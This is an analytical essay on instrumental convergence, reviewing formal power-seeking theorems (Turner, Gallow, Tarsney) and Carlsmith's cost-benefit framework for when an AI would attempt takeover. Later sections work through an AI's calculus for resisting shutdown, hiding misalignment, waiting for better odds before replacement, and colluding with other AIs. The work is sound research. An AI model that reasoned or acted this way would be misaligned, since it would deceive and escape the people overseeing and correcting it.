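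Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

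Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of him. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he were certain to get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. If the money is worth 50 to him and the wrong done to others counts for −200, the robbery scores −150, well below a day of honest work.

Arbital's test is harder to attack in this way, because it evaluates X using whole utility functions, including any scruples, and always compares it with the best alternative. If X passes, most of the agents counted would choose X, provided they choose optimally. But whether X passes depends on how many of the utility functions contain scruples and how much weight those scruples carry.

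Passing the test still wouldn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since earning a salary also counts as acquiring resources. Thorstad notes that very few people seek control of the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that a state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of the people who live in them.

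### Agents without scruples

A defender of Bostrom can answer that the inference holds for agents whose other goals don't weigh against the act. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he cares about other people. An agent that cared about nobody and was sure to get away with the robbery would gain the money without giving up anything it valued. Omohundro seems to have had such agents in mind when he said in his talk that they don't "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting resources.

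Thorstad also stresses that agents have more than one goal. The defender can reply that having many goals does not by itself protect anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about perhaps ten million strange things, none of which it could best achieve by leaving today's people happy, alive and free. Its goals give it no reason to avoid harming people unless at least one of them is about people, or about something that people are the best means of getting.

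This seems to me the form in which the inference is sound, but it assumes a lot. The agent has to choose by comparing outcomes. It has to care less about human welfare and anything else the act would damage than about what it stands to gain. And no peaceful option can be better once the agent has accounted for effort and the chance of failure.

Some people argue that the last condition is easy to meet, because getting resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about its desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent may need less time and energy for the same job, and saving those helps with most goals. But greater ability doesn't reduce a moral drawback, so Thorstad would find the robbery just as unacceptable if he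 became better at opening safes.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent agent could be indifferent to people, but it leaves open how likely training is to produce one, so it doesn't supply the missing premise about the agent's values. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the defender some help. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, a basic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than a basic attraction to it, so the usefulness of power may still lead the agent to seek it. But developers train AI systems for particular uses, so total ignorance is an odd starting point. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and says their values might make them disinclined to seek power.

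Many writers therefore support the premise by appealing to misalignment, developers' failure to give AI systems the goals they intended. Thorstad replies that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires much worse misalignment, such as an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or one that values some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh that harm.

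Two familiar routes to such an AI are a badly specified reward and a goal that carries over wrongly to new situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, illustrates the first with a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to test its drugs. The second occurred in a real program that learned to open chests with keys and, once keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad finds neither persuasive as a guide to advanced systems. He argues that developers needn't specify a superintelligence's goals so crudely, and that a model trained on text about nearly everything people know is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and it refused to give anyone tumours because that would cause unnecessary harm.

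GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what people would want. It is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would choose, since an agent can know what people want and give it no weight. Thorstad has better support for his claims that no known case of a goal carrying over wrongly comes close to the degree that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. He thinks informal arguments like these failed to persuade, which is why a growing number of theorists have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents would seek power.

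## What has been proved about agents with unknown goals

The simplest result of this kind concerns an AI that can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to a single end state, or stay on and choose freely among three other end states, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the AI wants, so we draw a utility for each of the four end states separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is optimal for 3/4 of the possible goals.

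Now suppose that staying on has a price. Perhaps the AI would have to deceive its operators, which takes effort and might damage something it values. Whatever the reason, staying on takes c off the utility of A, B and C. The share of goals for which staying on is optimal becomes

(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

| Price c | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
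| 0.75 | 8% |

Adding more end states increases the share of goals for which staying on is optimal, but never beyond 1 − c, where c is the value the AI loses by staying on. With n end states, the share is (1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1), which approaches 1 − c as n grows. No end state can be worth more than 1, so an AI that values being off at more than 1 − c won't give up c to stay on, however many alternatives it has. When c is 0.5, staying on is optimal for just under half of all goals even with a million end states.

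The answer also depends on drawing each outcome's utility separately. If A, B and C were three rooms that differed only in the colour of their walls, almost any agent would value them about equally. Staying on would then be optimal for only about half of all goals, even if the agent gave up nothing by doing so. Theorists have therefore looked for results that cover more complicated worlds and don't depend on a particular way of drawing the goals.

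### Swapping rewards between states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops a formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for which state comes next after each action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each time step it spends there. A reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

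Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well the agent could do from a state on average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, since the agent stays there whatever it wants. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three end states to choose from,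 the power is 3/4.

These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If the agent is certain to have a goal that rewards only being off, the off state is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping rewards between states. For example, a reward function might give 0.9 for being off, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. Being off gets the 0.9 in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. The result is the same for any four different numbers.

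Each way of assigning the numbers is a permutation of the original reward function, and "most" in the theorems refers to these permutations. One action beats another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its permutations make the first action strictly better as make it strictly worse. (The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which are permuted in the same way.) So "most" can mean exactly half, much less than the 90% in Arbital's test.

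Suppose an agent can go left into one room or right into another, and can't come back. The room on the right offers a copy of every option on the left, plus one more. Whenever a reward function makes left better, we can swap the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right, and the new reward function makes right better. Every goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many goals favour the room with more options as favour the other. This argument works at any discount rate, though the symmetry it needs is hard to find in practice. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase therefore has a reason not to break the vase at once, because breaking it would strictly reduce what the robot could do later.

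### The main theorem and its conditions

The main theorem covers many more environments, because it considers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. All that counts for such an agent is its long-run behaviour, meaning the share of its time that it ends up spending in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours that the agent can reach from where it is. The theorem has two conditions. D must contain a copy of D′, which we can find by swapping pairs of states. And the behaviours in D and D′ must have no states in common with any other long-run behaviour that could be uniquely best for some goal. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions

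P(D contains an optimal behaviour) ≥ P(D′ contains an optimal behaviour)

If D also contains something extra that would be uniquely best for some goal, the opposite claim is false.

In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost goes to a "game over" screen and stays there, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run behaviours. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die straight away, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which models usually represent as one state that the agent can never leave.

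The theorem is about where an agent ends up, so it is less informative about the route. A robot that tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room may still pause there. But it can't leave an off state once it enters one, so it must avoid that state completely to end up anywhere else.

A one-off penalty, however large, doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so it can't affect the theorem. A permanent penalty can change what the agent does. The theorem still holds, but its "most" may be of little use to a forecaster. Suppose staying on permanently takes 0.5 off the rewards of A, B and C, so that staying on is optimal for only 27% of goals. Swapping gives four versions of the problem, which differ in which one of the four states escapes the penalty. In the three versions where A, B or C escapes it, staying on is optimal for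 91% of goals, so staying on is optimal for most goals in three of the four versions, as the theorem requires. But a forecaster who knows that the penalty for resisting falls on A, B and C should expect the AI to let itself be switched off.

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, because for the others it is a detour. Likewise, someone at a central railway station can reach more places than someone at a village station, but most villagers have no reason to travel into the city first.

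The theorems also assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. In another example, a state has 10^(10^10) possible actions, and only two of them lead to a pair of end states that the agent can't reach any other way. A perfect planner benefits from the two extra end states. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find them, so in practice it has more power if it goes somewhere else. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition of power, based on the best policy the agent knows about.

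In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and his colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they note that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry their proofs rely on. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that they don't yet understand when a power-seeking agent would tend to disempower other agents.

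In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalized earlier results by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a specification of a goal and produces a choice. The procedure is "retargetable" if changing the specification can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for every specification that leads it to choose being off, there are three swapped versions that lead it to stay on. Then most specifications lead it to stay on, even if it often blunders or settles for the first option that is good enough. The argument doesn't apply to a procedure that shuts down no matter what goal we give it, and it still counts specifications without weighting them by how likely they are.

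Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled a universe divided into separate regions and proved that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will generally strip it of resources to use elsewhere, as long as doing so yields more resources than it uses up.

### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. His 2026 paper focuses on the theorems of Turner and colleagues and makes three objections to them.

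One objection is that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A theorem about avoiding shutdown supports a later step in the argument, by explaining why people might fail to switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. "Power" in these theorems also means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and Thorstad notes that an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. He seems to be right, and Turner and colleagues concede much of this in their caveats. Resistance to shutdown would still be a serious problem by itself, since people couldn't correct an AI with less dramatic faults.

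Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In every state there, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If the choice were between 1,000 ways of counting sheep and A, B and C, 99.7% of randomly drawn goals would favour counting sheep.

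If this result is right, designers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. The reason to doubt it is presumably that a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But in that case we shouldn't have given weight to the number of states in the first place, and being off might be no less attractive to the agent than a thousand kinds of harmless activity.

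A defender of the original conclusion should probably accept that last point and count only differences that agents are likely to care about. The world open to an agent that isn't switched off surely contains more such differences than a field of imaginary sheep, so the conclusion may survive. But it would then depend on a judgement about which goals are likely, which swapping rewards was meant to avoid.

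The objection that seems hardest to answer is that permutations of an agent's values don't affect what it does. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values or that he is lucky to be honest. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

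Swapped goals would matter to a forecast if small accidents in training could easily turn one goal into another. Turner and colleagues accept that some swaps may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it's a claim about how well designers can control what they build, and a proof about swapping goals can't establish it.

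### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and draws her desires at random under three explicit assumptions about probability. On average, she likes every possible world equally. She is as likely to like a world more than average by a given amount as less than average by that amount. How much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. Gallow calls an act convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from n acts is greater than 1/n, which is a very weak requirement.

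A "world" here includes both Sia's actions and their results. If she is calculating the digits of π and could pause to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful, she might decline just because she prefers not to pause. Gallow thinks an argument about real catastrophes has to allow for such preferences.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so when she has only two options, neither is convergent. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an act with a certain result is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. An act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds has an expected utility that averages a hundred draws, so it is rarely extreme. Sia's highest-ranked act therefore tends to have a fairly certain result, and so does her lowest-ranked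 act. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that no act out of three can have less than a 25% chance.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she now prefers, while changing them gets her a single third world. If the values she now places on the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

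The same reasoning favours acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. There is only a 10% chance that the first day's prize is her favourite, so she will probably wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. If Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, enhanced her own mind, she might even leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Gallow also doubts that having more options is always useful, because they take time to consider and may cause resentment in those who have fewer.

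He describes a game of Russian roulette to separate survival from having more choices. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or take a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. A Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at the start, because playing opens up more possible choices. The example shows that the option that leads to more choices can also be the one that risks death. But it depends on the safe option leaving Sia with nothing more to decide, which is unusual, because agents that stay alive usually face more decisions than agents that don't.

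Gallow also warns that a bias toward an action needn't make that action likely. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Likewise, a bias could make Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without making extermination likely.

### One plan or a whole class of plans

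The result about pairs of acts extends to long plans, at least for an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Any particular plan that involves building better technology is as likely to beat a particular plan that doesn't as to lose to it. When Gallow posted a draft on LessWrong, a commenter objected that this answers the wrong question.

The commenter compared a plan that makes a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. For a random goal, each plan is equally likely to be the better of the two. But instrumental convergence is a claim about whether the best of all plans starts with improving technology, and that depends on all the plans that start that way. Similarly, in the plane ticket example, one overpriced ticket didn't show that the traveller wouldn't fly.

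Gallow had already said that he didn't know which class of plans would be favoured overall. More plans may start with an upgrade, which counts in favour of upgrading, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. The commenter replied that we can remove both effects by making every result certain and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it upgrades. The commenter thought the upgrade would still be clearly valuable, though this would "depend a little" on how we draw the agent's desires.

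It can depend on that a lot. Suppose a dial stands at 0 and an agent has ten moves, each of which turns it up or down by 1. The agent can instead spend its first move on an upgrade that makes each of the other nine turn the dial by 10. It can finish at any of 11 positions between −10 and 10 without the upgrade, or any of 10 positions between −90 and 90 with it.

If the agent wants the dial as close as possible to some target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −90 to 90, the upgrade is better for 78% of targets, worse for 10%, and makes no difference for the rest. If we instead draw a separate utility for each final result, as Gallow does, an agent who loves 50 may hate 49 and 51, and the range of the dial doesn't matter. There are 10 results with the upgrade and 11 without it, so the upgrade is optimal for only 10 out of 21 goals, or 48%.

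The commenter is right that we have to compare classes, but that doesn't by itself restore Bostrom's list. The disagreement is about whether similar outcomes have similar utilities. Other commenters on the draft thought they do, and so objected to Gallow's assumption of independence. They have a good case, since almost any goal we can describe treats a world with one more or one fewer paperclip as nearly the same. If goals are smooth in this way, an ability to push the world further is useful for many of them. But an agent that had to give up something it valued to get the upgrade would still have to weigh one against the other.

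### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney assumes less about goals than Gallow. He doesn't require utilities to be independent, and unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't require the agent to collect rewards step by step. His agents move through a decision tree. The agent chooses at some forks, chance decides at others with fixed probabilities, and each path ends in an outcome. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each position therefore gives the agent a collection of lotteries to choose from, and the agent has more power if the collection is larger.

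One collection can be larger than another in several senses. Tarsney works out what each implies for a "random agent", whose utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, the distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

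| Position X ranks above position Y if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and some more | more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends Y's collection in every direction | certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's collection, and some more | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's collection in every direction | more likely to choose X than Y |

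A ranking is "weakly convergent" if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, "strictly convergent" if it is more likely to, and "absolutely convergent" if it chooses the higher position with probability 1. The result in the first row holds because every lottery available in Y is also available in X, so X is never worse, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries in X is better than anything in Y.

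This gives some support to several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. A surviving agent can also do nothing, which with a little idealisation leads to the same lottery, so survival can only add lotteries. Free information can't remove any either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. If money or computing power helps with every goal an agent might have, it extends the collection of available lotteries in every direction, and an agent would then accept at least some very small risk to get it.

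The words "free" and "can still do nothing" matter. In the opening example, the AI couldn't reach the off state once it had decided to stay on, so being switched off was the better choice under a quarter of goals. An AI that has to fight its operators to survive similarly gives up the outcome in which nobody fought. Tarsney admits that nearly every real choice closes off something, and that options will therefore rarely line up as the first two rows require.

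Relabelling covers more cases but gives weaker results. Suppose going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2, outcome 2 a probability of 1/3 and outcome 3 a probability of 1/6. Going down gives the agent a choice of two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other raises outcome 2 to 2/3 and lowers outcome 1 to 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus an extra one. But with or without the extra lottery, agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and agents with the opposite preference go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

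Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agent. When there are four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent veto an outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The other position lets it boost an outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

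| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither agent's type tells us which outcomes it likes, so both descriptions are compatible with complete ignorance on that point. But if most agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose the veto, and if most are hard to please it will probably choose the boost. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind is more common can't tell which position agents will treat as more powerful. (If we draw the four utilities separately and uniformly, each position is better for exactly half of all goals.)

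A forecaster may need to know a lot about how a system got its goals before using "it will seek power" to predict a particular choice. For example, suppose an AI can choose between a job that gives it control over a budget and one that gives it a veto over new projects. There may be no general answer to which job agents with many different goals would tend to choose.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

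This limit matters less if the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With that power, both kinds of agent in the table would get an outcome worth 1, and neither would need to know whether a veto or a boost was more useful. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than having absolute power, whatever its goals. No agent will ever have strictly absolute power, but small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly, so power that comes close is nearly as attractive.

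Agents differ greatly in how much they would give up for absolute power. On a scale where an agent's least favourite outcome is worth 0 and its favourite is worth 1, an agent that expects 0.3 without seeking power would give up almost 0.7 to have absolute power for certain, while one that already expects 0.95 would give up less than 0.05. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions in words, for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases in which seeking power means giving up a great deal.

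He doesn't calculate how likely an agent with random goals would be to seek power when it might fail and failure would leave it much worse off, which he considers the most interesting open question. He also points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses these theorems because "most" may mean only half, but it depends on having a reason to think the real chance is anywhere near the chance for random goals.

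One agent can gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. An AI with near-absolute power over the world would need people either to defer to it or to be unable to stop it, so for most goals that people would object to, it would gain power at their expense.

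Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less if future AIs operate in a world like the present one, with many strong competitors and nobody close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. If an AI could either run a large company or be left alone to do mathematics, each option would allow outcomes that the other would not, so we would have to know what the AI wanted before we could predict its choice.

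## When a risky bid for power is worth attempting

An AI that bids for power among strong competitors may fail, and failure may leave it worse off than not trying. Whether the bid is worth making depends on what the AI would gain, what it would lose, and how likely it thinks it is to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out these considerations in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and developed them in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025).

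Carlsmith compares the AI's favourite plan for taking over with its best alternative. The choice between them depends on five quantities, which he illustrates with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, but would then have to live in another country under a false name.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the employee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much the AI values its best alternative | How much she likes her job and salary |
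| Ambition | How much it values having taken over, apart from how it got there | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Her reluctance to lie and steal |
| Probability of success | Its own estimate of its chances | About 50% |
| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Her fear of prison |

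The framework is meant for an AI that makes plans and compares them, and Carlsmith lists the conditions for that separately.

### How likely success has to be

Carlsmith explains the framework in words and diagrams, but it translates easily into expected utility. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of success. Let S be the value of success after subtracting the cost of whatever it has to do on the way, so S combines ambition with inhibition. F is the value of failure and B is the value of the best alternative. The attempt has an expected utility of pS + (1 − p)F, and the AI prefers it to the alternative only if that is more than B. As long as success is better than failure, this means

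p > (B − F) / (S − F)

The top of the fraction is what the AI would lose by failing. The bottom is the whole distance between failure and success.

| Case | S | B | F | Success must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Failure is worse | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| Failure is worse and the alternative is better | 100 | 95 | −100 | 97.5% |
| Success is worth far more | 10,000 | 60 | 0 | 0.6% |

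In the starting case, the AI risks 60 points to gain 40. If people would punish a failed attempt, or if failure would destroy something the AI cares about, it risks 160 points for the same 40, and a 70% chance of success is no longer enough. In the third case, the AI is already so well off that success would add only 5 points, so it would have to be almost certain of winning. The last case is frightening because success is worth so much more that the AI would accept a 1% chance of it, even though the alternative is exactly as good as in the starting case.

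If S is no higher than B, the threshold is 100% or more, so no chance of success is good enough. If B equals F, the threshold is zero, because failing would leave the AI no worse off than behaving well, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Suppose the employee's job is worth 60 to her. The money and the life abroad are worth 90, but her dislike of lying and stealing takes away 20, so the value of success, S, is 70. If she fails, two outcomes are equally likely: she can't get into the system and goes back to a nervous week at work (50), or the police arrest her (−150). The value of failure, F, is therefore −50. She would need about a 92% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, and she has only 50%, so she stays honest. If the company never called the police, every failure would be worth 50 and she would need only a 50% chance. Since that is the chance she has,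 she would be undecided.

Inhibition matters more than the definition of S suggests, because an AI that lies to its operators has lied whether or not its plan works. Carlsmith counts inhibition in the successful cases and notes that it may also affect the failures. If lying lowers the AI's value for both outcomes by 20 points, S falls to 80 and F to −20, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 60% to 80%. If lying lowers both by 40 points, the threshold reaches 100%.

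All of this depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances, p. An AI that suspects an apparent opportunity is a test will set p below the real odds, and an overconfident AI may make a bid that isn't worth the risk.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI with a decent chance of success today may still prefer to wait for a better one, but its developer may replace it in the meantime. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and ordinary good behaviour is worth 60. The AI thinks an attempt today has a 70% chance of success, so it prefers an attempt to behaving well forever. But it expects a 90% chance next year, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will still be running by then. If replacement is worth 0 to it, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. The option of waiting therefore raises the chance of success it needs today from 60% to 72%, so it waits.

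If its chance of still running next year is only 70%, waiting is worth 63 and the AI tries now. (This ignores the value of a year of ordinary work, which makes waiting somewhat more attractive.) So a company that announces a replacement for its model might lead an AI that would otherwise have waited to try immediately. People also can't tell from a year of good behavior alone whether an AI is content or waiting for a better chance.

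While it waits, the AI can make smaller bids. Carlsmith points out that it may at first seek only a little more freedom, some extra resources or better odds of survival. Each of these bids has its own S, F and B, and success in one may raise the chance that a larger bid works later.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that hide their misalignment and have less than a 1% chance of winning significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable model, so waiting rather than bidding for power now helps it only if a later AI takes over and also serves its goals. The later AI might happen to have similar goals, but that wouldn't help an AI that wants things for itself in particular. The later AI might also reward its predecessor for helping, but the two can't agree on terms before the later one exists.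 Or the early AI could secretly shape its successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that this would work, since the developer has just failed to give the early AI the intended goals, despite having more freedom to test the results.

An early AI may therefore have poor prospects whether it waits or acts. This makes a bid for power that looks hopeless less absurd from its point of view, and also makes the AI a promising partner for a deal.

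### What changes when takeover is easy

Older arguments for expecting takeover rarely discuss these trade-offs. Carlsmith says this is because they assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Bostrom calls something close to this a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

If success is nearly certain, the risk of failure hardly affects the decision, however bad failure would be. A 99.9% chance of success exceeds even the 97.5% threshold in the table. An AI with many routes to power can also look for one that avoids its inhibitions. For example, an AI with an aversion to killing might have no aversion to designing another system that kills. A sufficiently powerful AI might also keep most of what was good about the alternative, B. Success then only has to be slightly better than B, which is plausible for many goals because power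 is useful.

Carlsmith uses a case from Bostrom to show how much the argument for takeover depends on assuming that takeover has no downside and can't fail. An AI with the task of making at least one paperclip makes one, then takes over the world so that it can check the paperclip repeatedly and make spares. Under that assumption, even this tiny gain is a reason to take over. Now suppose that the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and that a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. Trying gives it at most a 99% chance of having a paperclip, so it shouldn't attempt a takeover.

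The argument also has to be about a takeover that the AI can carry out, so S and p must describe the same takeover. Someone might be glad to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one they could capture only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. A forecaster who sets S to the value of the flourishing kingdom and p to the probability of capturing the kingdom with nuclear weapons has combined the value of one outcome with the probability of another.

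Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have an overwhelming advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could break through today's best attempts to contain it. But he expects slightly weaker AIs to exist before then, and people could have used them to improve security and watch for escapes. For AIs that can't take over easily, he sees no clean argument that they would try, only a list of difficulties that becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier. He thinks some earlier work, including his own 2021 report on power-seeking, passed over this too quickly.

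Several AIs acting together might take power where one would fail, but they would have to share it. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world alone, and a 95% chance if it joins nine others with different goals and they split the world equally. If its utility is proportional to its share and the whole world is worth 100, acting alone has an expected utility of 20 and joining the group has 9.5. If it values a tenth of the world nearly as much as the whole, joining has an expected utility close to 95. Carlsmith thinks it will be harder to avoid depending on the goodwill of many AIs than to avoid a single dominant one, since people would probably rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others.

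### Lawful gain and conquest

In comments on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that takeover can be easy for an AI without being rational. An AI that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services to buy an enormous number of paperclips. Conquest would have to yield more paperclips than that, and wars are wasteful. Other AIs would also have reasons to resist a would-be conqueror, whether or not they cared about people. Barnett therefore expects any future war for control of the world to have humans and AIs on both sides.

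This claim is mainly about S and B in the inequality. If lawful trade would get the AI 70, and conquest would get it 100 but destroy 35 in the process, then B is 70 and S is 65, so the AI shouldn't attack even if it is certain to win. Barnett adds that as takeover becomes easier, it may become less attractive relative to compromise, presumably because an AI that could easily conquer the world could also do very well in business.

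One commenter replied that these costs just meant that takeover wouldn't be easy. Barnett answered that an AI could have a high probability of taking over and still calculate that it would end up with one paperclip fewer than if it hadn't tried. He is right that the two claims differ, because a high p can't make up for an S below B. But the easier takeover is, the less a war would destroy, so the dispute is partly about how easy takeover would be.

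The commenter's better reply was that AIs could take control without violence. They might invent an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starved to feed a growing robot economy. Or they might get politicians to legalise heat pollution, then boil the seas with factories that copied themselves across the ocean floor. Barnett said he would call the second case violent and unlawful, at least if it relied on bribery. He conceded that his argument didn't cover a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily handed over control. This concession is large because gaining power lawfully may take fewer resources than war and still leave people with no power, so showing that an AI would avoid war doesn't show that people would be safe.

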